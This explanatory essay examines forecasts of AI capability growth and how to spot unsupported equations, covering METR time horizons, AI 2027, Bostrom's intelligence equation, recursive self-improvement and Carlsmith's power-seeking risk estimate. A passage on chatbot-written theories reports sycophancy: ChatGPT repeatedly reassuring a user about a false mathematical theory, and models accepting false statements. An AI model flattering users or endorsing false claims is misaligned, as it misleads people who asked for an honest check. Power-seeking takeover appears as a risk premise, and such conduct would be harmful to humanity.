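METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 110 days. These results provide a rough held-out test of the doubling times published in January. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, and GPT-6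 Astra came out a little over nine months later. Over that period, a doubling time of 196.5 days predicts growth to about 15 hours, 130.8 days predicts 24 hours, and 88.6 days predicts 49 hours. If the reported week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 88.6-day doubling time gave the closest prediction.

The result counts against the slowest rate but doesn't distinguish between the other two. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and a forecast that starts near the top of that interval and uses the 130.8-day rate exceeds 40 hours too. The new measurements also include much longer tasks, and the previous change of tasks changed some estimates by half.

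Doubling times seem to be more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is halved and the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects only the longest tasks would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

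### From test tasks to real work

Forecasting that AI systems will do a month of someone's job requires assuming that METR's tasks resemble the job. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Much real work has neither property. METR's November update also included some open-ended tasks, such as designing new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

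Data from inside AI companies also suggest a large gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates derived from METR's trend were 41 and 33 times longer. Some of the gap was expected, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

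The size of the gap doesn't show how fast in-house ability is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two figures for each month, with each group placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. This calculation is rough because each curve has only two points. Naam also found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Even so, the calculation suggests that in-house work may follow a similar trend from a much lower starting point. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast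 by 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, the delay will be longer.

An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A single time horizon averages over such differences, so it may be a poor guide to any particular job.

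### AI 2027 and faster-than-exponential growth

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The timelines model behind it estimated when an AI system could do the job of the best programmers at an AI company. One version extended METR's trend and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

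If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. The total time for all of them is

$$4+4(0.9)+4(0.9)^2+\dots=\frac{4}{1-0.9}=40\text{ months}.$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. If the horizon starts at one hour, the first ten doublings take 26 months and bring it to about six working months. The next ten bring it to more than 500 working years and take only nine months, compared with 40 months at a constant four-month doubling time. All the remaining doublings fit into the last five months.

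With this curve, the forecast therefore depends little on how long a horizon the job requires. It depends mostly on how long the first doubling takes and how quickly later ones shrink. METR's data constrain the length of the first doubling, but the 10% shrinkage is a judgement, and a small change to it has a large effect. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months instead of 40.

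The argument for the model's acceleration is that someone who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than earlier ones. If AI systems eventually handle tasks of any length, as people arguably do, their horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This is a reasonable argument about the curve's eventual shape, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun. METR compared an exponential with a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, on models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better within the tested range, but this can't exclude a later acceleration.

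In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main complaint was that the AI 2027 team had given too little theoretical or empirical justification for a curve with such drastic consequences. titotal also found that a graph the team had shared publicly did not show the curve their model used. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the technical criticisms and revised the model, but still defended faster-than-exponential growth as plausible. At the end of 2025 the team replaced the model with one that put the full automation of coding several years later. They attributed most of the change to assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point.

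The forecast's early record shows how easy it is to judge a curve too soon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. A commenter pointed out that the accelerating line in *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of that year, and called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the line. But Naam's version of METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the line predicted.

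By late 2026, progress had fallen further behind the forecast. According to Naam, the scenario's chart had AI systems completing tasks that take people months, on a scale like METR's, whereas METR's November update reportedly put the leading model at about a week. As an accelerating curve gets steeper, a delay of a few months produces a much larger gap in task length. Naam also compares the forecast with work inside companies and finds it more than 100 times too high. That is a less fair test of the curve, because the forecast used METR's scale and came with a warning that real work might differ from it.

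On another measure, the scenario looks too slow. In a separate study of Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as before (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reads this as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Anthropic had some of the key evidence redacted, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it supports the scenario's account of AI speeding up research but not the task-length curve, so the two predictions need to be judged separately.

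### Comparing rival formulas before the data arrive

A forecaster should run at least two plausible formulas, report the range of their forecasts, and state in advance which observation would distinguish between them. The table follows this procedure, starting from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In every row, the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Later doublings | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours, a working year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
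|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time | 7.0 | 16 | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |
| All take the same time | 7.4 | 20 | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Each takes 10% more time | 7.8 | 26 | 320 hours | 1,600 hours |

The choice of formula hardly affects the forecast date for reaching a one-month horizon. The starting point matters more, because a horizon of 20 or 80 hours in September 2026 would make the date three to four months later or earlier, respectively. A reasonable forecast is therefore about 4 to 12 months from September 2026, or January to September 2027. For a one-year horizon, the choice of formula alone changes the date by ten months.

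Growth could also level off, which none of these three formulas allows for. METR points out that early data are a poor guide to where that would happen, because a curve that levels off looks exponential at first. A forecaster who thinks a ceiling is likely should include one and explain how they chose its height. It also helps to include a model built on different assumptions. One by Thomas Kwa of METR, published in February 2026, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, years later than a simple extension of the accelerating curve gives.

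Telling the three formulas apart requires an observation that somebody can make. After one year, the horizons in the table differ by less than a factor of two, which is about the usual uncertainty in METR's estimates, so a measurement of 450 hours in September 2027 would be compatible with all three. After two years, the accelerating formula predicts a horizon of 27 working years, and nobody can time people on tasks that long.

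The doubling time is a better choice because it depends less on the exact human times. Over the second year it would average 1.8 months if growth accelerates, 3.6 months if the rate is constant and 5.1 months if growth slows. METR could measure it at 80% success, where horizons are much shorter and suitable tasks are easier to build. METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% in its earlier data, but would have to check that they are still similar. A forecaster could then commit to dropping the accelerating formula if the doubling time measured over that year is above three months, and should publish that threshold with the forecast.

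## Recognising equations that have no result behind them

Even a doubtful forecast from METR's data is based on measurements. Some equations are supported by neither measurements nor a proof, but people may still believe them partly because they are equations.

### An experiment with a meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. To test this, Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on how a foraging community shares food and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects",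 with the equation

$$T_{PP}=T_0-fT_0d_f^2-fT_Pd_f.$$

Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the plain abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. Half the participants saw the equation in the first abstract and half in the second, so a preference for one of the papers could not explain the result. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the standard deviations he reported.

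| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall effect is small. The equation moved the average by less than a quarter of the standard deviation of individual differences, which was 21 points. Experience didn't seem to help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

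The study included only 16 people with medical degrees, too few to tell whether there was an effect in that group. Eriksson's abstract lists medicine among the fields where he found no effect, while Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) reports that people with medical degrees were impressed too. Eriksson also cautions that he didn't test whether mathematical training protected the scientists, who may differ from the others in some other way.

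Readers of Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames* raised two more objections. First, participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so they may not have read carefully. Second, an abstract often mentions something that only the full paper explains, so a reader who trusts a journal's referees might reasonably assume that the equation makes sense in context. The second objection is a good one for journal articles, but it gives no reason to trust an equation in a blog post that no referee has seen. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, took the paper's message to be only that irrelevant mathematics can sometimes impress readers who don't understand it.

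Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Eriksson's study. The closest evidence is about irrelevant neuroscience, such as a remark about brain scans added to an explanation that doesn't need it. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that such remarks had a mild but statistically clear effect on laypeople. In their own preregistered study of 430 people, the remarks raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise, much as in Eriksson's results. But irrelevant technical detail can also put readers off. In their classroom experiment, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated a good explanation 0.83 on average without the brain scans and 0.28 with them, on a scale from −2 to 2.

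### Mathiness in machine learning

Researchers can also mislead themselves and each other with mathematics that is relevant but doesn't support their main claim. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses the economist Paul Romer's term "mathiness" for mathematics that "obfuscates or impresses rather than clarifies". Such mathematics mixes formal and informal claims without explaining how they are related. Vague definitions then hide problems in the theory, and the theory makes weak arguments look deep. Lipton recalls that when he was a PhD student, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers even when they are hard to decipher.

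One of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for adjusting a neural network's settings during training. Adam worked very well in experiments. The paper also included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, which are bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem didn't support the claim that Adam trains networks well. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but people kept using Adam because their confidence came from the experiments. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise their own work. Steinhardt admits that a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" in one of his papers had little to do with the algorithm it proposed.

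Another example is in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk. He wrote that the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how strongly the system resists improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt object that such an equation treats intelligence and optimisation power each as a single number.

The equation also allows almost any future. Suppose optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly, and if it falls in inverse proportion, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. The forecast therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes, which nobody knows how to measure. The equation can still help people see what they disagree about, but it is not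 evidence for any of the three forecasts.

Lipton and Steinhardt only speculated that mathiness was becoming more common, and later studies have examined related questions instead. *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (Fytas, Rizos and Specia, 2021) analysed reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that reviewers recommended acceptance mainly for originality, clarity and substance. This is weak evidence against the advice Lipton received, because a reviewer may think a paper has substance partly because it has equations.

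Removing equations would not be a good remedy either. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) reports that people took less time to reproduce machine-learning papers that had more proofs, up to about one proof for every two pages. Papers with no equations were slow to reproduce, while having up to five per page was associated with faster reproduction. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a moderate amount of mathematics helps readers implement a method.

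### The critical positivity ratio

In a 2005 article, the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada, who had run a laboratory for studying business teams, claimed that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish outside that range. They applied the lower threshold to individuals, couples and groups of any size. By April 2013 the article had 322 scholarly citations, and Fredrickson had written a popular book about the ratio.

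Nicholas Brown, then a psychology student at the University of East London, found the mathematics suspicious and wrote to the physicist Alan Sokal. With the psychologist Harris Friedman, they traced the number back through two earlier papers. As Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, explain, it came from equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in fluids:

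$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\sigma(Y-X),\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=rX-Y-XZ,\qquad \frac{dZ}{dt}=XY-bZ.$$

In the original equations, X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature, and σ, b and r are constants that depend on the fluid and its flow. Losada had recorded meetings of 60 eight-person teams while observers classified what people said. He renamed X "inquiry–advocacy", Y "other–self" and Z "emotional space", which he defined as the ratio of positivity to negativity.

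Brown and colleagues found no justification for any of the main steps:

- The equations need quantities that change smoothly over time. Losada had counts of remarks and never showed how he turned them into smooth curves.
- The equations assume that the three quantities affect only each other, without chance or memory. He gave no reason to believe this about people in a meeting.
- He multiplied X by Y to represent their "interaction", but many other ways of combining them would have been just as plausible.
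- He set σ = 10 and b = 8/3, which earlier researchers had chosen simply to illustrate the behaviour of a fluid.
- He set r equal to the number of "nexi", apparently the number of statistical links between pairs of team members.

The last step also contradicts the claim about groups of any size. If each pair can have a link in both directions, as Brown and colleagues infer, an eight-person team can have up to 56 nexi, but a couple can have only two. A couple therefore could not reach the r = 32 that Losada's simulated "high-performance" teams needed.

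The famous number can be recovered without any data about emotions. In the Lorenz equations, steady flow becomes unstable when r exceeds

$$r_{\text{crit}}=\frac{\sigma(\sigma+b+3)}{\sigma-b-1},$$

which is about 24.74 for σ = 10 and b = 8/3. In steady flow Z equals r − 1, or 23.74. Losada and Emily Heaphy had redefined emotional space in 2004, and their version amounts to subtracting 16 from Z and dividing by b to get the positivity ratio. The result is 2.9013. With b = 2 the same calculation gives 2.21, and with b = 3 it gives 3.22. The equations behave in much the same way for a wide range of constants, so nothing about people favours one of these answers over another.

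Fredrickson and Losada did have data from two samples of students, with 87 and 101 people. Those who were flourishing had average ratios of 3.2 and 3.4, and the others had 2.3 and 2.1. These averages fit a threshold of 2.9, but they fit one of 2.5 or 3.1 equally well. They also fit a steady improvement with no threshold at all, since the averages of two groups can't show whether there is a jump between them.

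### What the defenders withdrew and kept

In her reply, *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, Fredrickson (2013) wrote that she had come to see sufficient reason to question the mathematical framework and lacked the expertise to defend it. She and Losada then published a correction that formally withdrew the model and the predictions based on it.

She kept the claim that "higher is better, within bounds". Her evidence included the two student samples, studies of marriage and depression, and other studies in which very high levels of positive emotion went with worse outcomes. The claim is empirical and does not depend on the Lorenz equations, and Brown and colleagues had not called it implausible. She also thought a threshold might still exist and was worth testing.

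Some of the evidence in Fredrickson's reply counts against a universal threshold, though. In a study of 239 adults, even the middle-aged and older people who were languishing had ratios of about 3 or higher. She also pointed out that the measured ratio depends on the emotion questionnaire used, which means the threshold would change with the questionnaire and can't be a constant of human nature to five significant figures.

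Losada did not write a reply for the journal, but he told The Daily Tar Heel (2013) that new data from hundreds of teams "unequivocally" supported a threshold of 3 for high performance. *Positive psychology and romantic scientism* (2014), the critics' later response to comments, maintained that there was no empirical evidence for critical positivity ratios.

### Theories written with chatbots

Losada had to know the Lorenz equations to misuse them, but now anyone can ask a chatbot for a theory of alignment and get definitions, Greek letters and a numbered list of "theorems" within a minute. Notation is therefore no longer even weak evidence that the author has some training. The equations may mislead the author first, because the chatbot that wrote them can also praise them.

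Chatbots learn partly from people's preferences, and people often prefer agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. *BrokenMath*, a 2025 benchmark by Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev, gave models false mathematical statements and asked for proofs. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, but these statements were precise enough for a model to refute, and an equation with undefined symbols is not.

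*The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that, over three weeks, ChatGPT had persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, that they had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him. When he finally described the theory to Google's Gemini in a new conversation, it told him the theory was extremely unlikely to be real. But when the newspaper gave Gemini and another chatbot parts of the original conversation to continue, they went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had. One case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a long, enthusiastic conversation can affect a chatbot's answer more than the choice of model does.

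LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, received so much of this work in 2025 that its members wrote guidance about it. Raymond Arnold, a moderator, reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to chatbots. Many of these posts were about chatbots seeming to become conscious, so the figure only roughly indicates how many alignment equations people produce.

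*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide posted there in September 2025 by the user eggsyntax, argues that even a confident author should check, because far more people have wrongly believed that they made a breakthrough with a chatbot than have made one. It recommends starting a new conversation and asking for a careful critical analysis. This is a good way to catch obvious nonsense, as the Brooks case suggests. A favourable answer means much less, because it is still only a language model's opinion.

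A chatbot's help doesn't make a theory or a proof wrong. Lean can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it, but no software can check an equation whose author hasn't decided what the symbols mean.

### Four tests

The equation safety = alignment / capability, invented as an example, looks reasonable because most people would agree that better alignment makes a system safer and that a badly aligned system is more dangerous if it is capable. The following tests show how much the equation adds to those two claims.

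1. State each symbol's unit and how to measure it.
2. Replace the equation with a sentence and see what is lost.
3. Change the formula's shape and see whether any prediction changes.
4. Ask what result would make the author drop it.

For the first test, suppose the author measures capability by METR's time horizon and alignment by the share of test requests on which the model does what the user intended. A model with a 12-hour horizon that succeeds on 96% of requests then has a safety of 0.08 "per hour", which is hard to interpret. The number drops to about 0.0013 if the author measures the horizon in minutes. A constant in front of the fraction could fix the units, but somebody would have to estimate it from data.

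Safety also needs its own measurement. If the only way to calculate it is to divide alignment by capability, the equation is a definition and no observation can contradict it. Losada's variables also failed to meet this requirement. If X and Y were ratios of remarks, they could never be negative, but in the Lorenz equations they take both signs. If they were differences, their values would depend on the unit of time, which the Lorenz equations don't allow.

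For the second test, the sentence might be "Systems are safer when they are better aligned and less safe when they are more capable." This leaves out the equation's claims that doubling capability halves safety and that doubling both leaves safety unchanged. An author with no evidence for those claims should publish the sentence instead. Replacing the positivity ratio with "people with more positive emotions tend to do better, up to a point" loses only the thresholds, which were the unsupported part. But replacing the over-optimisation curve of Gao and colleagues with "true reward rises and then falls" would lose the position of the peak, which they had measured.

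The third test needs a rival formula that agrees with the same sentence. One is

$$\text{safety}=\frac{1}{(1-\text{alignment})\times\text{capability}},$$

which depends on how often the model fails instead of how often it succeeds. Suppose model A has an alignment score of 0.90 and a horizon of 2 hours, and model B has 0.99 and 4 hours. The original equation gives A 0.45 and B about 0.25, so A is safer. The rival gives A 5 and B 25, so B is safer. The two formulas would lead a developer to release different models, and the author needs a reason to prefer one. If the author's conclusions would be the same with either formula, they don't depend on the equation at all.

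For the fourth test, the author has to commit to a measurement. They might define safety as the average number of tasks a model completes per harmful incident. The equation then predicts that among models with the same alignment score, one with a 16-hour horizon will cause incidents 16 times as often per task as one with a 1-hour horizon. The author could agree in advance to drop the equation if incident rates across ten such models don't rise with horizon. If the author would instead conclude that the alignment scores were wrong, no result can refute the equation.

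## Using a rough formula to estimate or explain

A formula can fail some of these tests and still be useful. Multiplying several guesses together may be accurate enough to tell a risk of one in ten from a risk of one in a million, and an equation that nobody can test may still suggest a quantity worth measuring. Such formulas can mislead readers who forget how rough they are.

### What Bostrom's ratio leaves open

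In symbols, Bostrom's equation for the growth of machine intelligence, for which he gave no units, is

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R},$$

where I is intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement.

The table gives numerical examples of the three kinds of growth the equation allows. The examples use the assumptions that O equals I, intelligence starts at 1, and time is in years.

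| Recalcitrance | Intelligence at time t | After 6 months | After 0.9 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with intelligence, R = I | 1 + t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Constant, R = 1 | eᵗ | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Falls as intelligence rises, R = 1/I | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | Infinite since the end of year 1 |

Six months of data would not reveal which row was right, since the three values are still within a third of each other.

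Bostrom offered the equation as an illustration, not a forecast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, defended his book against a critical review in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which points out that he called his equations "intended for illustration only". One curve in the book reaches infinity after 18 months, and he adds that its assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. (With constant recalcitrance, a curve can reach infinity only if optimisation power grows faster than in proportion to intelligence.) His point was only that feedback speeds up progress more when AI does most of the work. But readers remember a curve more easily than its caveats. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, says the shape of one of his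 curves is "probably" an example and not a prediction.

Critics can over-read the equation too. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets optimisation power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, much as in the first row of the table, so there is no explosion. He writes that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance, although Bostrom does in the passage about physical limits. Benthall also has no measurement of recalcitrance, which is a bigger problem. He argues that a system's ability to make predictions has ceilings, since it can't calculate more accurately than perfectly or faster than its hardware allows. That shows that growth must stop eventually, but not how fast it is before then or whether the ceiling is anywhere near human ability. His point about data is better, because a system that needs new data has to wait for the world to supply it, however clever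 it is.

### Putting numbers on recalcitrance

Economists have a version of the ratio with terms that people can measure. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a 1995 model of research by Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of some kind of software and E the research effort. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ sets the overall speed. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A raised to the power λ − β. The path of growth then depends on the ratio r = λ/β, called the "returns to research". Efficiency reaches infinity in finite time if r is above 1, and growth slows down if r is below 1.

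If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about an eighth longer than the one before when r = 0.83, and about an eighth less time when r = 1.2. The second case is much like the *AI 2027* timelines model, where doublings also get shorter. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. With r = 0.83, this model produces no explosion, even though machines do all the designing.

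Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. Epoch AI converted these improvements into equivalent amounts of extra computing time and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95% interval, about 0.54 to 1.12, includes values on both sides of the threshold. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, the central estimates were above 1, but each came from a single data point and none was statistically significant. For the whole American economy, earlier researchers found an r of about 0.32.

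Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for automated AI research to cause a software intelligence explosion, meaning one that needs no additional hardware. In the follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and a co-author estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They call these estimates guesses, which is appropriate while nobody knows whether the returns are above or below 1.

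The choice of model may matter more than the data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing weighted at two-thirds, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, so r is about 0.96.

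But automated researchers add only labour. If the computers available for experiments stay the same, only a third of the input grows, and under one common assumption about how labour and computing combine, the effective value of r falls to about 0.3. If research strictly needs both labour and computing, there is no explosion whatever the value of r. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones model applies here at all. Jones built it for an economy growing by a few per cent a year, and it implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress instantly, though real experiments take time. They would prefer experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, to more estimates of r from the same poor data.

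### A feedback loop with a threshold

The most detailed attempt so far is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. Under their assumptions, this happens if

$$\underbrace{\text{return to research}}_{\approx 1}\times\underbrace{\text{research gained per unit of capability}}_{\text{unknown}}\times\underbrace{\text{capability gained per unit of efficiency}}_{\approx 6.5}>1.$$

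Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Capability is measured with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which puts benchmark results on a single scale. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is about 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points at least double the productivity of research, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

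Nobody has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They assumed that Claude had provided almost no benefit in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is too small for the loop to sustain itself. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker.

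However, the return to research is also uncertain. It equals the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They used a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year, but their paper also lists a more recent estimate of tenfold a year, which covers every stage of development. The table recalculates the product for both estimates, with research effort tripling each year as in their calibration. The smaller productivity gains in the table are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

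| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Five of the six values are below the threshold, but the last is above it. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would lower all six. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% figure is also an average over the whole period, and the effect of each point seems to be rising. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's nine authors, call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

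Even a product above 1 might not stay there. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If that step no longer needed any computing, overall efficiency would only double, and the other step would then limit further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also separate the skills that help with AI research from those that matter to the rest of the economy, because the first could accelerate without the second.

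This is a large improvement on Bostrom's ratio. Changing the scale of the capability index doesn't change the product, so the threshold doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of units. The paper also names the figures companies could publish to narrow the answer, starting with the share of their research budget spent on running AI models, for which it found no public data. The formula is still a heuristic with some measured inputs, because the linking assumptions haven't been tested together and a single disputed growth rate can change the answer.

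### A product of six judgements

Formulas for the risk from AI often multiply probabilities that are based on someone's judgment. The best-known example is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that people have often cited the power-seeking theorems to support. He breaks the claim that a catastrophe will happen before 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last two columns of the table show every probability shifted by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

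| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
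| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

A shift of ten points is small for judgements like these, yet the results differ by a factor of eight. Carlsmith's tests with low and high inputs gave about 1% and 40%. Moderate changes to the premises are enough to cover that range, since six premises at 46% each give 1% and six at 86% give 40%.

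The product also shows where better evidence would matter most. Raising the probability of the last premise to 100% increases the total by only about a twentieth, but raising the third from 40% to 80% doubles it. So arguments about how hard alignment is deserve more attention than arguments about whether permanently losing power would be a catastrophe. Anyone adjusting a premise's probability should check that the evidence is about that premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, but warns that the two sets, though closely related, are not identical.

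Critics object that splitting a claim into many stages lowers the estimated probability, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A single result can't show that 2% was wrong, but such estimates are prone to a real error.

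Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. A strong candidate passes each stage with probability 90%, and a weak one with probability 40%. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. Multiplying six of these together gives a 1.6% chance of passing all six stages. But a candidate who has passed five stages is very likely strong, so his chance of passing the sixth is nearly 90%. The correct chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 11%, which is seven times as high.

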